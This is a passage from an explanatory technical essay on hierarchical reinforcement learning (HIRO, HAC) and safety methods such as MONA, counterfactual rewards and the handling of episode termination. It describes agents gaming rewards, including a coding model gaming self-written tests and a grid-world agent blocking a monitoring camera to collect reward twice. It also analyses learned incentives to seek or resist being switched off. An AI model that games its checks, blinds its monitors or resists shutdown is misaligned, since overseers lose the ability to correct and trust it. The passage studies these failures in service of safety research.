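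HIRO bounds the low-level policy that moves the joints but lets the high-level policy plan far ahead, while MONA would bound the high-level policy. To apply MONA to HIRO, a designer could set the high-level discount factor to 0 and have an overseer score each subgoal. In Push, the ant first has to walk left, away from the target, which lowers its immediate task reward, so the overseer's score would have to be large enough to make up for the loss.

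The overseer can't score subgoals by playing out the rest of the task and measuring the return, because that again gives the high-level policy an incentive to find whatever subgoals lead to a high return. The frozen loan model was an example of this problem. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes, so that a model has less to gain by telling people what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this can bring back the multi-step strategies that MONA is meant to prevent.

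An overseer who approves HIRO's subgoals based on what they appear to mean can go wrong when their meaning drifts, but approving them based on the outcome of the whole task restores the long-range incentive. A compromise is to predict only where the robot will be at the end of the current period and let the overseer judge that state. The high-level policy could still exploit errors in the prediction, but only within one period.

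MONA also does not prevent harm within a single step, so Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep steps too short to have an unacceptable effect. A HIRO subgoal lasts one simulated second. In three-level HAC, a subgoal from the top level can last 100 movements, which leaves much more opportunity for harm.

MONA may also reduce performance, since the agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can recognize. In a programming task where the model wrote its own tests, ordinary training led to higher measured reward, but the model trained with MONA wrote better code according to separate, more thorough tests. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate, and they don't recommend it for current systems.

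### A single policy that learned the long task

The case for controlling an agent through its subgoals would be stronger if long tasks required a hierarchy. In 2019, Nachum and colleagues tested whether the two levels are necessary for learning or are mainly a good way to collect experience. They trained HIRO alongside a "shadow" agent, a single policy that output torques and learned from the task reward. The shadow agent trained on 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's, a split the researchers chose by tuning.

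They also gave the shadow agent multi-step rewards, so its training target summed the rewards from several recorded steps and then added an estimate of later rewards. Three steps worked best, and with that setting the shadow agent performed about as well as HIRO on Push and on two tasks in which the ant moved a small block to a target. It did slightly worse on Maze.

A single policy with multi-step rewards but without HIRO's experience made almost no progress on any of the four tasks. However, the shadow agent, a policy without levels, could learn from useful experience once the hierarchy had found it. It received HIRO's data throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show that it could have continued to improve without it.

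An agent can thus learn the long task without being divided into levels. HIRO's low-level replay buffer contains the same kind of experience that the shadow agent learned from, differing mainly in the reward attached to it. If a developer replaced the goal-reaching reward with the task reward, a policy could learn the whole task from those records. A developer might do this, for example, to replace two networks with one, but would lose the readable subgoals.

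### When short-sighted training isn't enough

A policy can learn long-range behavior even if its objective counts only the immediate reward. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the present reward, while cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. An agent with a discount factor of 0 should always defect, and agents trained in the ordinary way nearly always did.

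The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many agents at once and repeatedly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents that cooperated collected more reward over time, so the replacement step tended to keep them. Many agents ended up cooperating, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. Cooperation was more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

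HIRO's high-level policy has less power than this outer process. It sets subgoals that influence the low-level policy's weights, but it can't copy or delete those weights, as developers can. Nachum and colleagues reported the best policy from each HIRO run, out of about 200 evaluations. If a developer deployed that policy, its low-level weights would also have been selected for success at the whole task. One choice among 200 is weak selection, but automatic tuning that repeatedly copied the most successful agents would be much closer to the experiment.

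Krueger and colleagues also found a failure without any outer process. A standard Q-learning agent with a discount factor of 0 cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent couldn't observe its previous move, which tended to match its present one, so its estimates mixed the benefit of having cooperated before with the benefit of cooperating now. The low-level policies in HIRO and HAC observe both the state and the subgoal, which should make this mistake less likely.

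One remedy is to move the agents between copies of the environment, so that each agent's investment benefits a different agent. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in a simulation of news recommendations. A similar approach for HIRO would be to train the low-level policy under several high-level policies in turn, so that it wouldn't reliably benefit from an easier next subgoal.

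Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of MONA. It removes an incentive that reinforcement learning would create, but the policy could still have long-range aims from another source. They cite Richard Ngo's 2020 argument that a model trained on short-term reward might still learn to plan internally. This seems unlikely for the small networks in HIRO and HAC, which learn to control joints from scratch, but it would be a more serious concern if the low-level policy were a pretrained language model.

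### Leaving something out of the reward

HIRO's low-level reward in Push doesn't include the block, but the low-level policy gets more reward by moving the block if it stands between the ant and a subgoal. In their 2022 paper, Farquhar and colleagues explain that leaving something out of the reward doesn't remove the incentive to change it if it affects things the reward covers.

They illustrate their solution with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The researchers instead score each action as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then has no benefit, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

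A designer could score HIRO's subgoals in the same way, as if a fragile object would stay where it was. This requires a simulator or a good model of the environment, because the agent can't observe what would have happened if the object had not moved. The rule would also be wrong for the block in Push, which the ant has to move.

Even an agent with no incentive to disturb something may disturb it by accident. For example, a low-level policy that is indifferent to a vase can still knock it over. In a simulation of a recommendation system, the method slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

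The table shows which conditions from this research HIRO and HAC meet.

| Condition | Low-level policy | High-level policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training leaves out the task reward | Yes | No |
| Training ignores everything after a fixed number of steps | No | No |
| An overseer's judgment, not the outcome, determines the reward | No | No |
| The objective ignores gains from disturbing fragile parts of the environment | No | No |

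### What each level gains or loses from being stopped

Suppose a person can end an episode by switching the robot off. Training could teach the robot to seek this, avoid it or ignore it, depending on the rewards it expects afterward and how the software records the ending. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between two training targets:

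- If the ending is terminal, the target is r, the reward for the last step.
- If the ending is only a time limit, the target is r + γV(s′), which includes the estimated value of continuing.

The table applies these targets with γ = 0.99.

| Last reward | Expected return from continuing | Target if the stop is terminal | Target if the stop is a time limit | Effect of a terminal stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
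| −3 | −20 | −3 | −22.8 | Better by 19.8 |
| +3 | +20 | +3 | +22.8 | Worse by 19.8 |

Recording a stop as a time limit neither encourages nor discourages stopping, because the action before it has the same learning target as if no stop had followed. Recording the stop as terminal makes it attractive when the robot expects negative rewards and unattractive when it expects positive ones.

This effect is well known in imitation learning, where an agent earns reward for resembling an expert. In an example from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), the expert reaches a goal in two steps, with rewards of about 0.3 and 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the direct route returns 0.77. An agent that steps back once and repeats the first move gets 1.06, so it learns to delay finishing. *DERAIL* (2020) uses two simple tests, one with a reward of +1 at every step and one with −1, to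 check whether an algorithm is biased toward ending episodes late or early.

HIRO's low-level reward is never positive, so the low-level policy would have an incentive to choose a terminal stop in every task. The high-level policy would have the same incentive in Maze, Push and Fall, where the task reward is minus the distance to the target. In Gather, the high-level policy's expected return is positive once the ant collects more apples than bombs, so it would learn to avoid a terminal stop.

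The two levels can therefore have opposite incentives. A Gather episode ends when the ant falls over. If the software records a fall as terminal, the high-level policy loses future apples, but the low-level policy avoids future penalties, which gives it an incentive to fall. HIRO's ants scored well on Gather, so either this incentive was weak or the software didn't create it. But it can cause problems. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that an imitation method with only negative rewards failed to learn tasks that could end in several ways.

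HAC's rewards are also never positive, but HAC doesn't record running out of attempts as terminal. If the software treats a person's intervention the same way, the low-level policy has no reason to seek or avoid it. But if the intervention happens during a subgoal test and the software records an ordinary miss, the high level receives the full penalty of −H. It could then learn to avoid subgoals in places where people tend to stop the robot.

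A pause can have the opposite effect from a terminal stop. Suppose someone holds the ant still for 20 steps when it is 5 units from its subgoal, and HIRO keeps recording rewards. The pause lowers the low-level policy's discounted return by about 91, which creates an incentive to avoid being held. The designer can remove this incentive by leaving the pause out of the training data.

A shorter horizon makes all these incentives smaller but doesn't change their direction. If the reward is −3 at every step and γ = 0.99, a terminal stop lets the low-level policy avoid 297 in discounted future penalties. If its horizon ends with the subgoal period and five steps remain, a stop lets it avoid only about 14.6. With rewards of +3, a stop would make it lose the same amounts. The incentive disappears only when no future reward counts, as in MONA. Even then, the policy could have a reason to resist a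 stop during its present step if the overseer's approval rewarded resistance.

No published experiment seems to have measured how HIRO, HAC or a similar hierarchy responds to being stopped. The closest evidence is from a small grid world in the MONA paper, where an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Agents with a long enough horizon blocked the camera with one box so that they could push both boxes in and earn the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, which ended the episode.

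A comparable test for HIRO could place a switch-off zone on the ant's shortest route and measure how far the ant detours to enter or avoid it. Experimenters could record the stop as terminal in the low-level data, the high-level data or both to find out which level causes any detour.
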